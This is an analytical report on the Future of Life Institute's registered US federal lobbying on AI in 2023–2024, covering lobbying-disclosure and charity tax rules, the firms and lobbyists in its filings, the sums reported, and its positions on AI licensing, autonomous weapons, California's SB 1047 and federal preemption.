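# The Future of Life Institute's registered US federal lobbying on AI, 2023–2024

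## What US law counts as lobbying, and what a charity may spend on it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies. It became widely known in March 2023 through its open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report*. FLI spent $16,317,712 in 2023, of which about $9.9 million went to grantmaking, $3.2 million to education and outreach, $2.2 million to policy work and $1.0 million to management. It drew on an endowment funded partly by a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The policy work included the EU's AI Act and a conference on autonomous weapons in Costa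 Rica, so the $2.2 million does not show how much FLI spent on lobbying in Washington.

The main public record of federal lobbying is the set of forms that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. The act requires paid lobbyists to register and report, but it does not limit lobbying. Its definition of lobbying is much narrower than the everyday one.

### The federal definition

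The act, as published in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, a federal rule or policy, the running of a federal programme, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff. In the executive branch, they include White House officials, the top ranks of the agencies, generals and admirals, and political appointees in policy posts. An ordinary career civil servant at the Department of Commerce is not a covered official, so talking to one is not a lobbying contact.

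"Lobbying activities" are lobbying contacts and the work that supports them, such as planning, coordination with other lobbyists, and research intended for use in contacts. A person is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays for the work, the work includes more than one contact, and lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the time the person spends working for that client over three months.

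One person has to meet all of these conditions to count as a lobbyist, so a firm can lobby for a client without having to register. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, and the other spends 25% but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays.

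There is also a money threshold for registration. In 2023 and 2024, a lobbying firm did not have to register for a client that paid it $3,000 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists did not have to register if it spent $14,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) lists these figures as the thresholds before they rose to $3,500 and $16,000. The statute gives base figures of $2,500 and $10,000, which are adjusted for inflation every four years. The explanatory note on ProPublica's lobbying pages gives an out-of-date figure of $13,000 for in-house lobbying.

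Registration is due within 45 days. When an organisation's own employee gradually takes up lobbying, the 45 days run from that employee's second lobbying contact, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) explains. For an outside firm, they usually run from an earlier date, the day the client retains it to make contacts.

### What the forms contain

The registrant (the firm or organisation that files) registers a new engagement on Form LD-1. It lists the client, the issues it expects to lobby on, and each lobbyist, along with any covered government position the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years.

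The registrant then files a quarterly report, Form LD-2, within 20 days of the quarter's end. It lists the specific issues lobbied on, with any bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, the lobbyists who were active, and a single dollar amount. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, while an organisation with in-house lobbyists reports its lobbying expenses, which must include any payments to outside firms.

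That sum is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. In an example from the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. Below $5,000, the filer reports only "less than $5,000". Each quarterly figure can therefore be off by up to $5,000, and the total of four reports from one firm by up to $20,000. An error of $20,000 hardly matters for a corporation that spends millions, but it is 25% of the year's total for a client that pays a firm $20,000 a quarter.

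Much that a reader would want is not on the forms. Filers do not have to name the officials they met, date the meetings, or state whether they supported or opposed a bill. They do not divide the money among issues. Staff who fall short of the definition of a lobbyist do not appear by name, even if some of their time goes into the total. Donors mostly do not appear either. A registrant must name another organisation that puts more than $5,000 a quarter into the lobbying and actively takes part in planning or controlling it, but the act defines "organization" to exclude individuals, so a rich person's gift leaves no trace under this rule. (A separate provision covers foreign entities that finance a client in major part.)

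The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a random sample of lobbying reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) looked at 101 quarterly reports from July 2024 to June 2025 and estimated that filers could document the income or expenses on 94% of reports. However, about 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's past government jobs ("covered positions"). GAO found no statistically significant change in this problem from earlier years, and its previous audit sampled reports from July 2023 to June 2024, so the estimate is a fair guide to all of 2023–2024. A blank covered-position field is therefore poor evidence that a lobbyist never worked in government. The audits also sample only filed reports, and the law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered but did not.

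### How OpenSecrets makes a yearly total

Most press accounts of lobbying money quote OpenSecrets, a research group formerly called the Center for Responsive Politics. The group calculates its totals from Senate Office of Public Records data, according to the Center for Responsive Politics' *Lobbying Database*.

In reply to questions on OpenSecrets' data forum (Bach 2025, *Income vs Expenses*), Dan Auble, a senior researcher at the group, explained how it totals lobbying spending. A year's total is the sum of the four quarterly reports. OpenSecrets puts both firms' income and organisations' expenses in a single "Amount" field, so adding every record can count the same money twice. If a charity spends $20,000 on its own lobbyists in a quarter and pays an outside firm $30,000, the firm reports $30,000 and the charity, correctly, reports $50,000. Adding the two gives $80,000 for $50,000 of lobbying.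 OpenSecrets marks the records that belong in a total so that users can leave out the duplicates.

If a client never files for itself, its total is the sum of what its firms reported, since no spending is reported twice. Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying Methodology*, which describes an older site built on the same data, sets out that rule and adds that only the latest version of an amended report should count. No method gives a reliable total for a single issue because, as Auble notes, most reports list several issues and don't show how the money is divided among them. A claim that a group "spent $100,000 lobbying on AI" holds only if AI was the only issue it lobbied on.

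### Five cases

If FLI pays someone to meet Senate staff and argue for changes to a bill, the meeting is a lobbying contact, and no exemption applies. One meeting alone would not make anyone a lobbyist, but a firm that FLI retained for a series of them would have to register once it met the time and money tests. Even a call that looks routine can count. In one official example, a former chief of staff who now lobbies calls her old boss to ask about a bill's status. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate presume that her client expects the call to be part of an effort to influence him.

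The act does not count testimony to a committee, subcommittee or task force of Congress as a lobbying contact. In October 2023 Max Tegmark, FLI's president, addressed a Senate AI Insight Forum, where, according to FLI, he recommended a central federal agency and liability for developers of advanced AI, among other measures. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened these closed forums outside the committee system, so the exemption does not clearly cover them, and Tegmark's remarks may have been a lobbying contact. One appearance would not have made him a lobbyist, because the act requires more than one contact, and he probably would not have met the 20% test either. The act also excludes unpaid volunteers from its definition of an employee. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax returns, shows no pay from FLI to Tegmark in 2023, though it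 shows $409,755 from related organisations.

A published policy paper is exempt, because the act excludes material that the author distributes to the public. The work behind it may still be a lobbying activity, depending on its purpose at the time of writing. If FLI's staff wrote a paper to give to Senate offices, their hours would count towards the 20% test and, for an organisation with in-house lobbyists, towards its reported expenses.

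Grants to other advocacy groups fall outside the definition of lobbying because they are not communications to officials. In 2024 FLI gave $250,000 in general support to Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI policy, according to FLI's *2024 Annual Report*. Encode would have to register if its own lobbying met the tests, but its filings would name FLI only if FLI helped both to fund and to run that lobbying, since the official guidance treats merely donating as a passive role.

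Finally, the LDA covers federal legislation and federal officials, not state bills. FLI describes California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, as the centre of its US policy work in 2024. None of that work was lobbying under the LDA, except any material that staff also prepared for use in Washington, so FLI could have done it without filing a federal form.

### The tax rules for charities

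Lobbying on SB 1047 does count under tax law. FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and the tax definition of lobbying covers attempts to influence legislation at any level of government, including "grassroots" appeals that urge the public to contact legislators. The tax definition is narrower than the LDA's in another respect, because most efforts to shape a federal agency's rules are not attempts to influence legislation.

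By default, a charity may not devote a "substantial part" of its activities to lobbying, and the statute puts no number on "substantial". Most public charities can swap this test for a fixed spending formula by making what tax lawyers call the 501(h) election. The ceiling depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly everything it spends on its mission, including administration. Applied to FLI's total spending, the formula gives:

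| Exempt-purpose spending | Rate | 2023 ($16,317,712) | 2024 ($17,399,050) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The rest | 5% | $740,886 | $794,953 |
| Sum | | $965,886 | $1,019,953 |
| Ceiling, with the $1 million cap | | $965,886 | $1,000,000 |

The $1 million cap applies once a charity's spending reaches $17 million. The allowance is $225,000 on the first $1.5 million of spending plus 5% of the rest, and 5% of the remaining $15.5 million is $775,000. FLI spent $399,050 more than the $17 million threshold in 2024. Total spending slightly overstates exempt-purpose spending, because the tax code leaves out some fundraising and investment costs, but this makes little difference, since removing $100,000 from the base lowers the allowance before the cap by only $5,000.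 A charity of FLI's size that made the election could spend close to $1 million a year on federal and state lobbying combined, with no more than a quarter of the ceiling going to grassroots appeals. It would owe a 25% tax on any lobbying spending above the ceiling.

The election can also change what an LD-2 figure covers. A charity that reports its lobbying to the tax authorities under this system may use the same figure for its LDA expenses by marking the "Method B" box on the form. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate do not let it subtract state or grassroots lobbying first, so an in-house total under Method B can include work on a California state bill. Lobbying firms cannot use Method B, so their reported income does not have this problem.

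Whether FLI made the election is unconfirmed. Charities report their lobbying on Schedule C of their annual tax return. ProPublica's summary of FLI's returns has figures for revenue, spending, pay and assets, but none for lobbying.

FLI is very probably a public charity, free to lobby within limits. ProPublica, which takes its data from the Internal Revenue Service, labels every FLI return from 2014 to 2024 as Form 990, the return for public charities. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, a page on a site for grant seekers, labels the 2024 return Form 990-PF, the one for private foundations, which cannot make the 501(h) election and owe a 20% tax on money they spend on lobbying. But Grantable's figures for 2024 ($6.3 million in assets and $136,000 in net investment income) match the return that ProPublica lists as a Form 990, so the two sites are almost certainly using the same document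 and Grantable has the wrong label. If FLI never made the 501(h) election, its lobbying is limited by the "substantial part" test, and the $1 million ceiling does not apply.

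## The firms, lobbyists and sums in FLI's filings

FLI has hired at least two lobbying teams in Washington, one by early 2022 and the other in the third quarter of 2023. The teams' filings up to early 2024 list seven lobbyists, whose names and former government posts are on record. The sums the two teams reported for 2023 and 2024 are unconfirmed.

The names come from ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, which has a separate page for each engagement:

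| Lobbyist | Team | Covered positions listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tony Samp | First | Senior policy adviser to Senator Heinrich; senior legislative assistant to Representative Heinrich and Representative Lampson |
| Nathaniel Bell | First | Senior legislative assistant to Representative Robert Andrews |
| Liz Albertine | First | Chief of staff, among other posts, to Representative DeLauro |
| Callie Fuselier | Second | Staff assistant to Senators Breaux and Reid |
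| Patrick Kirby | Second | Intern or extern at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the State Department |
| Jordan Cooper | Second | Special assistant to the Secretary of Transportation |
| Matthew Cutts | Second | None ("n/a") |

ProPublica includes everyone who appeared on any filing for an engagement, so some of these people may have worked for FLI only briefly.

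### The first team, probably at DLA Piper

Samp, Bell and Albertine very probably worked for FLI through DLA Piper, a large law firm. According to DLA Piper, Samp heads the AI policy practice in its Washington office. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) for another client, Lazarus AI, lists him with the same three government posts. But that registration took effect in May 2024, and Samp may have been at another firm when FLI first hired him.

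The bills named in the team's filings show that FLI was lobbying well before the pause letter of March 2023. They include the annual spending bills for commerce, justice and science for 2022 and 2023. Congress settled that funding in March and December 2022, after which there was little reason to lobby on either bill. The oldest bill named, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, became law in December 2020, but it is weaker evidence of a start date because a firm can keep citing a law after Congress passes it.

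The end date is harder to work out. The newest bill on the list, the Senate's commerce, justice and science bill for 2024, dates from mid-July 2023, so the team filed at least one report after that. ProPublica lists the House of Representatives ten times among the bodies contacted, which suggests about ten quarterly reports. Ten consecutive reports from the first quarter of 2021 would end with the second quarter of 2023. That last report was due on 20 July, a few days after the Senate bill appeared. The second team started in the third quarter, so FLI may have replaced one firm with the other, but this evidence is indirect and the two engagements may have overlapped. If the early start date is right, FLI may have hired lobbyists before it received the Buterin gift later in 2021.

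The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, appears twice among the bodies contacted. Both entries are at the end of ProPublica's list, which puts the oldest reports last, so the team probably lobbied the White House only early on.

Former congressional staff can tell a client which aide handles an issue, when in the year a committee drafts its bill, and what kind of request an office is likely to accept. They may also find it easier to get a meeting. Samp and Albertine were a close match for FLI's needs at the time because five of the eight bills on the list are spending bills. Heinrich sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the Senate's versions, and DeLauro chaired its House counterpart in 2021 and 2022.

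According to DLA Piper, Samp was also the founding director of the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus and the main author of Heinrich's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a $2.2 billion bill. The forms list neither role among his covered positions, presumably because he did both as part of his job for Heinrich.

### The second team, at Dentons

In June 2024, ProPublica's page on the second engagement listed a registration and reports for a third, a fourth and a first quarter, almost certainly the third quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024. That would mean FLI hired the team between July and September 2023, four to six months after the pause letter. The registration describes the expected work as "Advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues" and names no bill.

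The firm is Dentons, another large law firm. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* page, which summarises lobbying filings, names Dentons as FLI's firm and lists Fuselier and Cutts among its lobbyists. A quarterly report by Dentons (2026) for another client, the satellite company Astranis, lists Cooper.

This team's listed government experience was much less relevant than Samp's and Albertine's. Fuselier had been a staff assistant, a junior congressional job, to Breaux, who left the Senate in January 2005, more than 18 years before FLI hired the firm. Three of Kirby's four internships were with financial regulators or the Treasury's financial crime unit. He probably did not need to list any of them, since agency interns do not normally count as covered officials. Cooper had held a more senior post, but in transport.

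These disclosures don't show that the lobbyists are poor at their work, because the form covers only government posts and omits any knowledge or contacts they gained in private practice. Cutts's "n/a" is also weak evidence that he never worked in government, because GAO often finds problems with this field.

All six members of Congress in the table are Democrats. That suited a client better in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers, than in the second half of 2023, when Republicans controlled the House. But staff often have good relations with the other party, and the filings do not show which offices the lobbyists contacted.

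### The sums for 2023 and 2024

The evidence supports a rough timetable for the two firms but no confirmed amounts:

| Period | First team (probably DLA Piper) | Dentons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2023 | Probably active | No report |
| Q2 2023 | Probably active | No report |
| Q3 2023 | Unclear | Report filed |
| Q4 2023 | Unclear | Report filed |
| **2023 total** | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Q1 2024 | Unclear | Report filed, possibly with no lobbying |
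| Q2–Q4 2024 | Unclear | Probably active |
| **2024 total** | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

It is unclear whether Dentons lobbied for FLI in the first quarter of 2024. ProPublica lists the government bodies contacted under the two 2023 reports but none under the report for that quarter, so either Dentons did no lobbying for FLI or the data have a gap.

An unconfirmed figure of $310,000 for 2024 appears on a secondary website, but the site's own check failed to support it. The figure is plausible, since it averages $77,500 a quarter, a little below the 2025 average of $90,000 a quarter, based on a reported total of $360,000. If Dentons did no lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, the other three quarters would have to average about $103,000, which is higher than the 2025 average but possible. Even if the $310,000 figure is correct, rounding means the true amount could be between $290,000 and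 $330,000.

The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 have no line for lobbying. Payments to law firms most naturally belong under "legal and professional", which came to $1,903,783 in 2023 and $2,032,368 in 2024. These totals are a loose upper limit on what FLI paid law firms for lobbying.

FLI evidently counts all of "contracts and awards", the other line that could include lobbying fees, as grantmaking. That line was $1,185,295 in 2024, exactly the amount by which the grantmaking total in FLI's annual report for that year exceeds the audited figure for grants. Lobbying fees in 2024 were therefore very probably below the $2.1 million in the legal and professional line, and probably far below it, because that line also covers lawyers and consultants who did no lobbying. The $310,000 figure would be about 15% of that line.

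### Lobbying and the policy budget

The Future of Life Institute spent $5,316,827 on policy research, outreach and advocacy in 2024. If the $310,000 figure is right, registered lobbying made up less than 6% of that total, and most of FLI's policy spending went to other work.

Most of what FLI describes as its policy work in 2024 was not federal lobbying. Its staff joined conferences on autonomous weapons in Sierra Leone and Austria, published a guide for diplomats on the subject, and built an online tool for reading the EU's AI Act. They also convened experts to grade the safety practices of six AI companies. In the United States, they concentrated on SB 1047, a state bill.

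Lobbying firms' reports also leave out advertising costs. The FCC's *Political Files*, the records that broadcasters must keep of political and issue advertising, include an order and an invoice for FLI at one station. The station uploaded the order on 12 September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The timing suggests a connection to the bill, but the listing does not give the advertisements' subject.

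None of the seven lobbyists appears on FLI's staff lists for 2023 or 2024, but FLI also employed a director of US policy, Landon Klein, and a director of policy, Mark Brakel. It paid them a combined $406,415 in 2024, including benefits, according to ProPublica. That is more than the unconfirmed lobbying figure for the whole year. A firm's report would not include any of this pay, even if Klein joined the firm's lobbyists at every meeting, or fees for any ordinary legal advice the firm gave FLI.

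FLI's policy spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, from $2,161,384 to $5,316,827. Its legal and professional costs rose by only $128,585, so lobbying firms' fees can explain very little of the increase unless FLI sharply cut its other costs in that category. Spending on marketing and communication rose by about $901,000 and payroll by about $975,000, but these figures cover all of FLI's work and don't show how much of the growth went to policy.

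### Since 2025

Reported lobbying totaled $360,000 in 2025, up 16% from 2024 if the 2024 figure is right. FLI's total spending grew by 165% that year, to $46.2 million, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025. Lobbying was 0.8% of that total. FLI's quarterly average of $90,000 in 2025 was not unusual for Dentons, which received $105,000 from Astranis for lobbying in one quarter of 2026.

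Congress.wiki gives a total of about $450,000 "through March 2026" without a clear starting point. This very probably covers only the five quarters from January 2025, not all of FLI's federal lobbying, since five quarters at $90,000 make exactly $450,000. The page also lists five recent reports, all from Dentons, and does not mention the first team, Kirby or Cooper. If the total went back to 2023, only $90,000 would be left for everything outside 2025, and the $310,000 figure for 2024 could not be right. Two other Dentons lobbyists, Chris Fetzer and Elaine Hillgrove, appear alongside Fuselier and Cutts, so the firm seems to have changed part of its team after early 2024.

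FLI's accounts for 2025 list several sister nonprofits whose boards include its executive director, including Future of Life Action and Research. Any lobbying these groups pay for would appear under their own names, so a search for filings under FLI's name alone could miss it.

FLI has since added another firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles, which has listed FLI as a client since 18 February 2026. Dentons also reported lobbying for FLI in the first quarter of 2026, so the two engagements probably overlapped. A total for 2026 will have to include both firms' reports.

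## What FLI lobbied about: AI bills, autonomous weapons and preemption

In its federal filings, FLI described its main issue only as AI policy and named eight bills on government spending and technology. None of the eight is mainly about autonomous weapons or federal preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject), though FLI campaigned publicly on both. It also asked Congress for much stricter AI rules than those bills contained.

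### The bills named in the filings

Dentons's registration for FLI lists only "artificial intelligence policy issues", a phrase that covers almost any AI bill. ProPublica lists bills for FLI's earlier lobbying team but none for Dentons, so Dentons probably named no bill in its reports through the first quarter of 2024. Whether Dentons named any later in 2024 is unconfirmed.

The earlier team, probably at DLA Piper, was more specific, and ProPublica lists eight bills for it. The last column of this table is an inference.

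| Bills | What they were | FLI's likely interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H.R.133 | Combined spending law for 2021 | Money for AI research and standards |
| H.R.4505, H.R.8256, S.4664, S.2321 | Commerce, justice and science spending bills for 2022, 2023 (House and Senate versions) and 2024 | The same |
| S.1260, H.R.4521, H.R.4346 | Bills on chips, research and competition with China | Permission for agencies to expand their AI work |

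ProPublica misleadingly lists H.R.4346 as the "Supreme Court Security Funding Act of 2022". Congress reused the bill for the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories and authorises research spending. FLI was almost certainly interested in the science part. An authorisation only permits spending, and agencies get the money through yearly spending bills, so a group that wanted more AI research had reason to follow both the act and the spending bills.

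S.2321, the Senate's commerce, justice and science bill for 2024, is the only one of the eight that Congress took up in 2023 or later. The most likely reason for FLI's interest is that the bill funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and ways of measuring whether products meet them. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress or a regulator could later turn NIST's tests into requirements, but NIST needs staff and money to develop those tests. The bill also funds the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research on AI, and the office that controls exports of advanced chips.

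InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a site run by a conservative research group, supports this reading. It describes FLI as lobbying for more federal spending on AI safety research and for a stronger NIST framework. But the profile's footnote for that claim links to NIST's own page on the framework, so it is weak evidence of what FLI's lobbyists did. A different group concerned about AI risk did later lobby on this spending for such reasons. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by Jeffrey Starr, linked the 2027 commerce, justice and science funding to AI alignment research and to NIST's centre for AI standards.

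### What FLI asked of Congress

FLI publicly asked for much more than research money. In July 2023, the month Dentons's first reporting quarter began, FLI published a statement by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, urging Congress to regulate advanced AI immediately (Aguirre 2023, *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*). In October, Tegmark was one of 23 experts who spoke at the Senate AI Insight Forum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. He made five recommendations.

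In May 2024 the four senators who led the forums published their conclusions, known as the Senate AI Roadmap. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) welcomed it but called for faster action. A month later, FLI published detailed proposals in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). FLI mainly objected that the Roadmap left committees to devise the rules, which could delay any law until it was too late.

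The two sets of requests compare as follows:

| Subject | Tegmark, October 2023 | FLI, June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Independent audits and a licence before release | The same, with numerical thresholds for the most advanced models |
| Federal agency | A central authority for general-purpose AI | The same, starting inside the Energy or Commerce Department |
| Liability | Developers liable for harm their systems cause | Strict liability for the most advanced models, and a presumption of negligence for the next tier |
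| Security | Cybersecurity standards, and registration of large computing purchases and training runs | Chips that can prove their location and allow remote shutdown in an emergency |
| Research | More money for AI safety | Money for chip security and for public computing resources |

Under both versions, a company would have to show that its system was safe enough to release, much as a drug maker must before selling a drug. Encode Justice and Future of Life Institute (2023) jointly proposed a licensing system with the same requirement, under which a developer would also have to show that a system's likely benefits outweighed its risks.

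Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, went further on what he called uncontrollable AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability at almost every mental task. He opposed licensing their development until regulators could be "absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient. Regulators can rarely be that certain, so this amounts to an indefinite ban, whereas the pause letter had asked only for a temporary halt.

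The June 2024 paper proposed requiring an audit and a licence for models that passed any one of several thresholds. FLI's examples were 10²⁵ operations of training computation, 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data, or a set score on a test of ability or risk. FLI considered computation the best available predictor of a model's abilities before testing, but worried that companies would find ways around a single measure.

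By FLI's count, fewer than ten systems had passed the computation threshold. The other thresholds would have covered many more, because passing any one threshold was enough to require a licence. Under the example figures, Meta's small Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, would have needed one. Critics object that rules like these favour large companies.

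Strict liability would have made a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. US law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. An activity qualifies if it is uncommon and carries a foreseeable, highly significant risk that reasonable care cannot remove. FLI argued that training the most advanced models met both conditions, since only a handful of companies could afford it and many experts thought the risk could be catastrophic. It is easy to accept that such training is uncommon, but the claim about risk is harder to accept because the evidence was mostly expert opinion and not a record of accidents. FLI cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which, by FLI's account, roughly half put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

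In the paper, FLI also backed specific bills, including the ENFORCE Act, on exports of AI systems, the NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas of people, and the AI Labeling Act, on marking AI-made content. None of them is among the eight bills in the earlier team's filings, which is unsurprising if that team stopped work in 2023. Another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, did name the AI Labeling Act, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. FLI may have left these bills to its own staff, or Dentons may have lobbied on them under its general description.

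FLI addressed these requests mainly to the Senate, but ProPublica lists only the House as contacted in Dentons's two reports for 2023. If the list is complete, Dentons lobbied only the House while FLI's leaders concentrated on the Senate. But the list may well have gaps, because it also shows no Senate contacts for the earlier team, which named three Senate bills and included a former adviser to a senator.

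### Autonomous weapons

FLI wants an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. Its June 2024 requests to Congress on military AI were more modest, and a treaty was not among them. FLI asked Congress to:

- keep nuclear launch systems separate from the Pentagon's new AI-assisted command network
- require boards of AI ethics officers in the offices that develop, buy or use military AI
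- bar AI systems from defence use unless they reach 99.999% accuracy, under test protocols that the Pentagon's AI office would write
- turn the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons into law, and strengthen it
- fund defences against autonomous weapons that work without explosives or projectiles.

The fourth request would probably have changed the most. The policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite it, but if it were a statute, only Congress could change it. FLI also wanted the standard to be "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners for a treaty often use. The phrase has no settled definition, so FLI asked for a Pentagon report on what it should mean in practice.

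The accuracy rule would be hard to apply. A rate of 99.999% allows one error in 100,000 decisions, and measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. A system that recognises tanks almost perfectly on a clear day may do much worse in smoke.

The obvious bill for all five requests was the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Pentagon policy each year. FLI's paper cited the draft for 2025 several times. ProPublica's listings for both lobbying teams up to early 2024 don't mention that bill or autonomous weapons. The closest match is H.R.133, which funded almost the whole government for 2021, including the Pentagon, so it is weak evidence of interest in weapons. The filings don't rule out lobbying on the subject, because Dentons's general description could cover military AI and the full text of its 2023 and 2024 issue entries is unconfirmed. By contrast, the 2026 report that Starr signed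 names both the House and Senate versions of the defence bill.

The work FLI describes is mostly diplomacy abroad. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, FLI advised Costa Rica's government on a regional conference that produced a joint Latin American position in favour of a treaty. West African states worked towards a similar position at a conference in Sierra Leone in April 2024, and a conference in Austria later that month drew representatives of 144 states. The LDA did not require FLI to report its work with foreign governments.

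FLI has continued this work, and reported co-sponsoring a September 2026 forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin that November.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the focus of FLI's main US campaign in 2024, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

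FLI was evidently willing to support SB 1047, although the bill was much milder than FLI's requests to Congress. The bill did not require a licence, and its computation threshold was ten times higher.

The LDA does not cover state bills, so this campaign might not appear in FLI's federal filings. California keeps a separate lobbying register, and any sum that FLI reported there is unconfirmed. Even a complete state figure would miss part of the effort. FLI's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) credits its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, a coalition that included Encode and the National Organization for Women, with an "instrumental role" in supporting SB 1047 and other legislative efforts. Some spending on SB 1047 may therefore be in that campaign's budget.

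After the veto, FLI predicted that similar bills would succeed. In 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices. Encode describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as a central figure behind the law. FLI's 2024 grant to Encode may have helped the SB 53 campaign, but FLI did not give it specifically for that.

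### Preemption

There is little sign that federal preemption of state AI laws was a major part of FLI's federal work in 2023 or 2024. None of the eight bills in the earlier team's filings is about preemption, and the subject does not appear in Dentons's registration or in FLI's summary of its June 2024 recommendations to Congress. FLI did have a strong reason to oppose preemption, because it could have cancelled a state law like SB 1047.

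The main evidence to the contrary is a phrase in FLI's 2024 annual report, which credits the deepfakes campaign with a part in "federal preemption debates in the U.S. Senate" but gives no bill or date. FLI appears to have published the report in 2026, so the phrase may refer to the much larger preemption fight of 2025, although the report's opening letter refers to 2025 as the coming year.

That fight began when House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to President Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing their own AI laws (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI Laws*, 2025). The House passed the bill in May 2025. Forty state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 140 organisations opposed the moratorium (Future of Life Institute, *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation*,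 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

The 99-1 margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025) describes it as going from likely to dead within a few days. Once it was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its leading Senate advocate, voted to remove it.

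FLI released a video advertisement against the moratorium, and its chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, told the *Washington Post* that AI companies would face fewer rules than a nail salon. Neither the advertisement nor the interview was a lobbying contact. If Van Beek spent enough of his time lobbying Senate offices, FLI would have had to register him as an in-house lobbyist, but Congress.wiki lists only Dentons lobbyists for FLI.

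Dentons's reports for the second and third quarters of 2025, when the House and then the Senate voted, are therefore the filings most likely to record FLI's lobbying on preemption. Congress.wiki summarises Dentons's work as AI policy and related science and technology issues, without mentioning preemption. It is unconfirmed whether the reports themselves mention it.

The dispute continued after the Senate vote. In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, urged Congress to pass temporary preemption. The Trump administration also challenged state laws in court. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and a court blocked enforcement within days, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Colorado's attorney general had already agreed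 to pause enforcement, so the order is weak evidence of how a judge would rule if a state defended its law.

By about August 2026, federal AI legislation had stalled while states kept passing binding rules, according to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress. FLI's newer lobbying firm, BG Advocacy, started too late to lobby on the moratorium. The U.S. Senate (2026) record of its engagement describes FLI only as a "Non-profit focused on transformative technology". Any work the firm did on preemption would appear in its quarterly reports for 2026.

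## Whether the Buterin gift bought influence in Washington

Vitalik Buterin's gift very probably paid for most of FLI's federal lobbying from 2024 on, and perhaps earlier. It is much harder to show that the lobbying changed federal policy, and companies had far more lobbyists working on AI than FLI did.

Brendan Bordelon reported on the gift in a March 2024 Politico article, "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". InfluenceWatch cites the article for the size of the gift and for a criticism that FLI's proposed limits on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would protect large companies from start-ups.

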